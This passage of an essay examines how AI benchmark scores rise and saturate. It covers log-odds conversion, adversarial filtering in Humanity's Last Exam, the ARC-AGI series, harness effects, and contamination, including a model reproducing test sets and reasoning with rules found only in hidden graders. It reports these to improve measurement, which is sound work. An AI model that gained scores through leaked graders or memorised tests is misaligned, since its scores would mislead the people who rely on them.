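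Sampling error also grows near the top of the log-odds scale. On 198 questions, a score of 95.45% has a standard error of 1.5 points, or about 0.35 units with a ceiling of 100%. The step to GPT-6 Astra is only 0.22 units, which is smaller than that error. Converting to log-odds spreads out the top scores, but the differences between them still depend on a handful of questions. Epoch AI (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, and Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models.

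The same problem occurs near the floor. In Anthropic's table GPT-3.5 scored 28.1%, which converts to −3.1. Adding one standard error, about 3 points, would raise the converted score to −2.4, and subtracting one would put the raw score below the guessing rate, where log-odds are undefined.

The conversion from scores to ability also depends on the assumed shape of the curve linking them. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic function mainly for simplicity, but the cumulative normal curve and the Gompertz curve are alternatives. The Gompertz curve is an asymmetric S that is steepest at 37% of its height and approaches the top more gradually than it leaves the bottom.

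With a ceiling of 100%, progress on GPQA Diamond from December 2024 to February 2026 was about 15% slower than in the year to March 2024 when scores are converted using the logistic curve. It was 25% slower using the cumulative normal curve and about 50% faster using the Gompertz curve. All three curves show much faster progress from March to December 2024 than in either of the other periods, so that result is fairly reliable.

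Better statistics may not settle which curve is right. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted logistic and Gompertz curves to the best GPQA Diamond scores over time and compared them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The logistic curve got 16.7 and the Gompertz curve 16.8, effectively a tie. A straight line in log-odds means that ability grew steadily if the logistic curve is right, but the scores alone can't establish that it is.

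### How well real scores fit an S-curve

Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, which found that benchmark scores generally follow a rough S-curve, both over time and as developers use more computing power. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 publicly available models and found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in fact followed a smooth S-curve.

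These studies usually plot scores against the logarithm of computing power. If developers multiply their computing power by the same factor every year, an S-curve on that axis is also an S-curve in time. If that growth slows, scores could flatten early even if the relationship between computing power and scores stays the same.

Later papers have extended the finding to the work developers do after a model's initial training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score a model can reach after this work, given the computing power used in its initial training. An S-curve had an error of 2.2% on data not used to fit it, compared with 3.6% for a baseline that ignored computing power. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-curve for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and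 learns from its results. The curve has three parameters: the score at which it levels out, its steepness, and the computing power needed for half of the total gain.

*EdgeBench* (2026) compares the shapes more directly. It followed five models as they worked on 134 tasks for 12 hours and averaged their scores. A logistic curve in the logarithm of time fitted better than three other S-curves, including versions of the cumulative normal and Gompertz curves. The fit improved with the number of tasks averaged, as expected if the smooth shape comes from mixing tasks of different difficulty. But these curves show a single system learning over hours, so they are only indirect evidence about records set by different models over years.

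For such records, Krakauer's results are mixed. He compared the two S-curves with a straight line on five benchmarks, with only seven to ten records each:

| Benchmark | Logistic (AIC) | Gompertz (AIC) | Straight line (AIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

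Analysts usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as negligible. By that standard, only two benchmarks show a clear difference. An S-curve fits better for GPQA Diamond, and a straight line fits better for MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores can't rise past 100%, so the straight line probably fits MATH better because the records cover mostly the middle of the climb, where an S-curve is nearly straight. The fitted ceilings are also unreliable. The Gompertz curve for HumanEval levels out at 104%, which is impossible, and the logistic curve for GPQA Diamond levels out at 92%, a score that models have since passed.

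Individual models' scores can also differ systematically from the fitted curve. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The formula gives each model a single number for ability, so it can't represent a model that is stronger at code than at images. If a specialist model sets the record on its best subject, the frontier curve will jump by more than the model's general ability justifies.

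Sometimes the log-odds curve also bends sharply. On ARC-AGI-1, the log-odds rose by 0.7 units in the four years before o3, then by 1.8 units with o3 in at most a year. The upper and lower limits on scores can't explain that jump, because the conversion to log-odds already corrects for them.

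## Finding out how the starting difficulty was set

The limits of the scale make a curve steepest in the middle, but so many curves start just below the steep part largely because of choices the designers make. On the harder of the two invented benchmarks in the previous section, the best score took two years to get from 2% to 13%, then began to rise quickly. If its makers had published it in year 2, the curve would leave out the two slow years, start at 13% and climb at once.

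Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which scores started at zero, and that designers now have to be cleverer. His rule of thumb is that if someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a useful task and it still can't, the task can be made into a benchmark.

His rule guarantees a low first score but not a fast rise afterwards, since models might fail at the task for a decade. Tests like that probably get less attention. They also produce few new records, so Ott and colleagues would have excluded many of them, because their study only included curves with at least five entries. The benchmarks people remember are therefore likely to be the ones that models began to solve soon after launch.

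An analyst can recover some of the missing early scores by running older models on the new test. It also helps to find out how the designers chose the questions, because some selection methods lower the first scores more than the subject's difficulty alone would.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the items that chosen current models get wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe a version of it in four steps:

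1. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions with short, checkable answers. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.
2. The submission system tried every question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview.
3. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.
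4. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the surviving questions and asked for changes. The organisers and a smaller group of reviewers then picked the final set.

The system logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. The public test has 2,500 questions, or about one for every 28 attempts. One question could account for several attempts, so these figures don't show that the models could answer most of what the experts wrote. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by altering the number of options.

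Experts reviewed the questions because a model can fail a question that doesn't test advanced knowledge. Reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, which is one reason some of the official answers are disputed.

These were the scores at launch:

| Model | Used in the filter | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 |
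| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5 |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4 |

(The makers removed faulty questions after the launch, which may be why Stanford HAI's chart has o1 at 8.8%.)

"The low scores were the point," according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Converting scores to log-odds magnifies these movements. The step from GPT-4o's 2.7% to o1's 8.0% is only 5.3 points, but it comes to 1.1 log-odds units, about as much as the whole gain on GPQA Diamond between March 2023 and March 2024.

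Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI reported a record of 38.3% for that year. By August 2026, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 55.5%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis has since moved the exam to the legacy section of its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, and its main index uses HLE-Diamond instead.

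### What happens when the same model tries again

Filtering out the questions a model answered correctly can make its score rise later even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any attempt. On its first run it gets about 300 right, and the designers remove those. Its recorded score on the other 700 is 0%, because it failed all of them. If the same model takes those 700 again, it will get about 210 right, or 30%, and a chart of the two results would show a 30-point gain.

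Some of the first failures were bad luck, and bad luck doesn't usually repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The size of the effect depends on how much luck was involved. If p is the model's chance on a given question, and the designers keep only questions that it failed on k separate attempts, the expected score on the next run is

Σ p(1 − p)ᵏ / Σ (1 − p)ᵏ

where both sums run over all the original questions. The table applies this to three sets of 1,000 questions. The model would score about 30% on each set before filtering.

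| Chance of a correct answer | Kept after one failure | Score on rerun (%) | Kept after four failures | Score on rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 700 | 30 | 240 | 30 |
| 50% on half, 10% on half | 700 | 24 | 359 | 13 |
| 100% on 300, 0% on 700 | 700 | 0 | 700 | 0 |

If the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, as in the last row, there is no false gain. In the mixed case, repeated filtering shrinks the false gain because it removes most of the questions that the model had a good chance of answering correctly.

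Models do miss questions they could have answered. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models groups of four closely related elementary prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group. If misses fell entirely at random, a model that got 97% of single prompts right would get four in a row about 89% of the time. Many of the failures therefore look more like chance than fixed gaps in ability, at least on easy prompts.

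### Testing for a false gain

The most direct check is to rerun the models used to filter the questions. Phan and colleagues did this when they measured their launch scores. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 had failed nearly all of these questions during selection, but scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the rerun. The false gain was at most about 8 points, and part of that came from multiple-choice questions, which one model was allowed to get right during selection.

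The launch scores already include this rebound, so it can't explain any of the later rise from 8.0% to 55.5%. If someone had plotted the filtering result, 0%, as the first point, the rebound would have accounted for part of the rise.

The rebound may differ between models because they were not all run at the same temperature. Phan and colleagues used a temperature of zero where they could, which makes answers vary as little as possible. They could not do so with o1, so its answers could change more between runs. This could explain part of its lead over GPT-4o.

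A second check is to compare the models used in the filtering with similar models that were not. If the filter mostly selected questions that those particular models happened to get wrong, the other models should score clearly higher. Grok 2, which was not used, scored 3.0%, no better than the older models that were. DeepSeek-R1, also not used, scored 8.5% on the text questions, against 7.8% for o1, which was. These differences are too small to suggest that the filter put the models used in it at much of a disadvantage.

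The exception is o3-mini, which scored 13.4%. It scored much higher than o1 in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%), but lower in the humanities (5.2% against 8.8%). If the filter had simply handicapped o1, o1 would probably have trailed in most subjects. It seems more likely that o3-mini is better at mathematics and physics, though the comparison includes too few outsiders to rule out a modest handicap.

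An older experiment gives more reason to worry. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. They trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models, trained separately, on the remaining questions.

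Filtering with stronger models lowered nearly every model's scores. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about 33%. So the filter found questions that were hard for models in general. But models built on the same base as the filtering model lost the most, and the ranking of models depended on which model did the filtering. The filtered sets also contained a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the added difficulty came from questions whose correct answer was in doubt.

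A model's handicap is hard to separate from its ability. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared 15 models from the developers whose models had helped to build it with three general-purpose models from other developers. Two of the families involved in building it had higher scores, but both were already known for strong safety training, so either bias or skill could explain the results. Rerunning the identical model avoids this problem, so it is a good first check.

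The evidence suggests that filtering lowered the starting scores on Humanity's Last Exam but did not cause the later rise. If models had stopped improving in early 2025, their scores on reruns would have stayed near the launch values. The filter mainly changes what the early scores mean, because the makers had already removed questions that models could answer. A score of 3% therefore did not mean that a model lacked 97% of expert knowledge, and a rise from 3% to 55% does not mean that models learned half of what experts know.

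### The ARC-AGI tests and the theory behind them

Designers can also start from an idea about what AI lacks. In 2019, the researcher François Chollet built the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles around a kind of rule-finding that was easy for people but hard for the AI systems of the time. The main check on each task is whether people can solve it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. The second version includes only tasks that at least two members of the public solved.

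ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles of earlier versions with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a trial with about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers did not select for skill at puzzles.

| Version | Launch | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
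| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | 75.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) gives the 3% result for OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 95.8% result for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the separate public competition, the top score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Those entries have to run offline, so the largest companies' models were not the only ones to improve.

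*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, with Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

The series supports one part of the selection account. Each new version came out when models were failing it, and ARC Prize says that "as frontier AI capabilities advance, our benchmarks must advance with them". Joining the charts end to end would show scores repeatedly collapsing and recovering because new tests were released.

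ARC-AGI-1 fits the rest of this account poorly. It also began with low scores, but four years after the 20% in the table, the record was still only 33%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that a public competition then raised the record to 55.5% by November 2024. A month later, o3 reached 75.7%. A low starting score evidently doesn't guarantee that a fast rise will soon follow. Chollet had built the test around a weakness that larger models did little to fix, and scores rose only when developers found other approaches.

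Scores on the later versions rose quickly, and a false gain from filtering can't explain that. Such a gain might take a score from 0% to 8% or even 30%, but nowhere near 95.8%. In log-odds, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 3.0 units in the roughly seven months to December 2025 and by another 3.6 in the following year. Perhaps the methods that finally worked on the first version carried over to its successors. Developers had also begun to target the series, and the scores alone don't show how much this contributed to the rise.

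An advantage of basing a test on a theory is that a high score can count against the theory. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so the expected gap was gone within six months. ARC Prize treats this as real progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules.

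### How the harness changed the starting point

Part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

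| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness, where the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

The effect predates Astra. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Its official score was 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger effect. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored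 99.95% with the Strands agent toolkit, compared with 30.16% officially. This loss of memory probably also lowered some of the very low scores at launch, though it is hard to guess by how much.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which result should count. ARC Prize wanted identical conditions for every company's model, and thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the plain harness. OpenAI argued that no benchmark measures a model apart from the software around it, and that the settings it favored were the ones its products use. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes the two results side by side.

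A curve that mixes scores from the two setups can be misleading. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Plotting that figure after Sol's official 7.8% would show a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the standard harness was 55. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter, but the test still separated the leading models on the standard harness, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

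A score on ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, rather than giving the share of questions answered. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The log-odds conversion assumes a count of successes and failures, so it doesn't strictly apply to these scores.

### A test that models had partly solved before its release

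Designers can also misjudge where the steep part of the curve will be. Epoch AI built MirrorCode with METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In this benchmark, a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can read the documentation and run the original. Its version must give exactly the same output as the original on every test, including tests the model has never seen.

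Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI liked the format because the difficulty could keep rising, from tiny utilities to programs with millions of lines. He meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks by the time he discussed it on the Epoch AI podcast, before the benchmark's release. He concluded that designers may underestimate future progress even when they try to allow for it.

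*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced its preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full version followed in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*).

One program that Opus 4.7 rebuilt was gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so they did not fully complete the task. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that the work took 14 hours and cost $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Adamczewski stressed on the podcast that such estimates of human time are guesses.

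MirrorCode's public scores start at 56%, partway through the rise. Its makers estimated that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, in a passage that Import AI (2026) quotes. If the test had come out then, its first year would have shown a gain of about 26 points. A reader who saw only the 56% might think the test was easy, or wrongly assume that it came out too late to be useful. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of release is informative, because it measures progress that people had only sensed.

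Epoch AI has since made the starting point harder. Its leaderboard runs only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages. It also allows up to 10 billion tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, while the original study allowed 1 billion on most tasks. Leaving out the small programs lowers scores and the higher token limit may raise them, so the 56% from June can't be the first point on the leaderboard's curve.

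## Separating general gains from gains on the test alone

Once a benchmark is public, developers can study its questions, train on similar ones and test each new version of a model on it. Part of the rise in scores that follows is often a test-specific gain, which disappears when the same model is given new questions of the same kind.

A model can also keep its gain on new questions but lose it when the format or subject changes. Experiments that test these possibilities sometimes seem to conflict only because one changed the questions and another changed the training.

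### Learning how to answer

A base model, which is a language model that has had only its initial training, has mostly learned to continue text. It may have learned the answer to a multiple-choice question and still fail to reply with the right letter, so teaching it the format can raise its score quickly. Better prompts and harnesses also get more out of the ability a model already has, as with Claude 3 Opus on GPQA Diamond. Such gains generally carry over to new questions and to users with the same setup. They also stop early, because once a model always answers in the right format, more training on the format can't raise its score.

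*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect of format by asking the same questions in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees four options and picks one. In the cloze version, it sees only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation.

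The researchers compared base models trained before and after November 2023, allowing for the computing power used in training. In the cloze version, the two groups differed by about a point or less on MMLU, the science test ARC Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. In the multiple-choice version, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU, 12 on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they would probably have led in both versions. Their advantage seems to have come from skill at multiple choice rather than extra knowledge.

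### Practice on similar tasks

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 because around then developers began reporting that they used task-like material, such as questions with answers, in initial training. Training on such material isn't cheating, because the test questions themselves stay out of the training data.

The main experiment used 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal computing power, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

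To check that practice could create such a gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of only the older models on the same material. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after both groups practised further. The researchers compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

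*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applies the same idea to mathematical reasoning. A model first learns the format by reinforcement learning on a single solved problem. It then practises on the test's own questions without seeing the answers, and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the majority of its attempts.

They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and several versions that other researchers had trained further. In the published scores, those versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After equal practice, the average lead almost vanished. Only a version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

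Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains come from familiarity with the task and not from better reasoning, but that may go too far. The 27 points come from scores in other researchers' papers, so differences in setup may account for some of them. The practice might also have taught the base model to reason better, in which case both routes led to a real improvement. The models do not seem to have improved by memorising the questions, since those that practised on half of a test did almost as well on the other half.

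Equal practice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because scores can depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel trained one model on worked solutions from different collections, and its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

Developers can also tailor a model to a test earlier, when they choose which web pages to train on. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple selected documents that resembled benchmark questions and trained 7-billion-parameter models on them. The questions came from either ten common benchmarks or 39 others. The researchers compared these models with models trained on documents chosen by a general quality filter.

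| How the training documents were chosen | Average on the 10 common benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| General quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks raised their average by 1.7 points and lowered the average on the others by 2.1. Targeting the more varied 39 did not lower scores on the ten. Narrower targets hurt scores on other benchmarks more. In a smaller training run, a model trained on documents similar to HellaSwag scored only 28.7% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while one trained on documents similar to MMLU scored 53.0%.

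Leaked questions can't account for the gain on the ten tests, because removing web text that overlapped with the test questions changed the average by only 0.2 points. The gain would probably hold on new versions of the same tests. The losses that came with it showed up only on other tests.

### Leaked questions

Contamination raises a score by letting a model recall an answer instead of working it out. *CoEval* (2026) describes a very small model that was deliberately trained on 200 public science questions until it had memorised them. It then scored 100% on those questions, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. The small model's 26-point drop is too large to be luck, although the 7-point gap between the two models could be, given so few questions.

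Leaks on this scale also occur in public models. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in its input. In total, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems with their official solutions, including one with a spelling mistake from the original, and 80% of GSM8K with the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

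The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

The recalculated score is a lower limit, because a model may be able to solve a memorised problem without relying on memory. On HumanEval, ERNIE reproduced 158 of the 164 problems and solved all six of the others. On GSM8K, its published scores imply that it got about 92% of the reproduced questions right and 86% of the rest, a modest difference, although some of the rest may also have been in the training data. ERNIE's training data clearly included the tests, but only fresh questions could show whether it is the best or the worst of the four.

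Tests of software agents also give evidence of gains on the test alone. Qin and colleagues checked whether models' reasoning on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks, contained rules that exist only in the hidden grading tests. An automatic judge found such rules on nine of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for a music task, K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the grader checks, although the task never mentions them. Akhtar and colleagues had such leaks in mind when they proposed that public tests saturate faster than private ones.

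### Reporting the best of many attempts

Even without training on a test, a developer can raise its reported score by taking the test several times and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions there and choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

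To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them.

The margin of error on the identical copies was about 20 points either way. At that level of noise, the best of 27 identical copies would come out roughly 20 points too high on average. Another 27 copies would add only about 3 points, so this gain also runs out quickly. It would disappear with a fresh set of votes. If the versions really differ in quality, part of the advantage is genuine, because the developer has found the one that voters like best. (The paper's simulation covers that case, but the text gives two different results for it, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20.)

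Voters' questions are useful for training as well. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On a test made of Arena questions, with another model as judge, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Their MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra data did not help there. This is only weak evidence that the gain was narrow, since a multiple-choice knowledge test would hardly reward better conversation. (Several of the researchers had also submitted their own models to the Arena.)

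### Testing models on a fresh copy

When developers keep choosing whichever version of a model scores best on the same test questions, they can end up fitting the model to those questions without training on them. Researchers call this test-set reuse, and by 2019 they had reason to worry about it with ImageNet, which had been heavily used for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original method as closely as they could, taking pictures from the same website and a similar period and giving the labellers the same instructions.

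Every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. The fall could have come from chance, harder photographs, or models fitted to the old test set. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about a point at most. If fitting to the old test set were the cause, later models should have fallen further, because their developers had had more opportunities to tune them to it. But later models fell slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. The researchers could also recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new photographs. They concluded that the new photographs were harder.

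AlexNet, an influential early model, fell from 56.5% on the old photographs to 44.0% on the new ones, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model therefore beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 on the new ones. In log-odds, the gain on the new photographs was about nine tenths of the gain on the old, so nearly all of the progress carried over by either measure.

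Zhang, Da and colleagues did something similar for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They hired people to write a new test of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without help from AI. When other people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so the new test was not harder for them.

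The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The leading models' scores hardly fell. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved over half of the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests some memorising.

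The leading models may have seen the old problems too. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall on the new problems, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of the answers.

Leading models' scores do fall on new versions of harder mathematics problems. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn each original problem into a small program that generates new versions with different numbers and wording and calculates the answers. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four sets of problems. These included two sets from AIME, an American school competition, and Beyond-AIME, which is harder but much less widely used.

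| Test | Original problems (%) | Fresh versions (%) | Change (points) | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 95.2 | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3 | 57.3 | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 72.1 | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5 | 70.3 | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

GSM8K and Beyond-AIME serve as controls. If rewriting made problems harder in general, scores on Beyond-AIME should have dropped too, but they did not. Scores fell only on the two tests that were both hard and widely available, and they fell twice as much on the older one. The same pattern appeared when two other language models rewrote the problems.

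This is good evidence of familiarity, but each year's competition has only 30 problems. The published margins of error account for differences between the 16 models but not for the small number of problems, so they understate the uncertainty. Some new versions may also be trickier than the originals. In one example, a model treated a grid as square, which was true in the original problem but not in the new version. The model may have been recalling the original, or it may have made an ordinary mistake on a trickier problem.

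Coding agents also lose points on altered tasks. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When Qin and colleagues reran it, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. They did not alter any unfamiliar tasks in the same way, so some of the loss may be because the changes made the tasks harder. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, which is about the size of the sampling error.

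### How much of the early rise carries over

These results can be read as evidence that early gains on a benchmark are largely teaching to the test, or that much of the gain is real, at least for similar questions, because fresh copies of the benchmark mostly preserve the rankings. Both readings can be right. A fresh copy of GSM8K contains the same kind of problem in the same format, so a model that has practised on thousands of similar problems will do well on both the original and the copy. Fresh copies can therefore reveal memorised questions but not the effect of practice. Giving models the same practice before comparing them removes that effect from the comparison, but a model that has practised arithmetic problems is still more useful to someone who needs them solved.

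Stable rankings are also weaker evidence than they look. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83%, so a few points of inflation could hardly have changed their order, but leading models today are often only a few points apart. In the AIME 2024 comparison, the order held fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but GLM-4.6 fell from joint fourth to twelfth. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), rewording the questions of six benchmarks lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their order. If all scores are inflated by the same amount, the ranking stays correct but the frontier curve is too high. If the inflation grows over time, the curve is also too steep.

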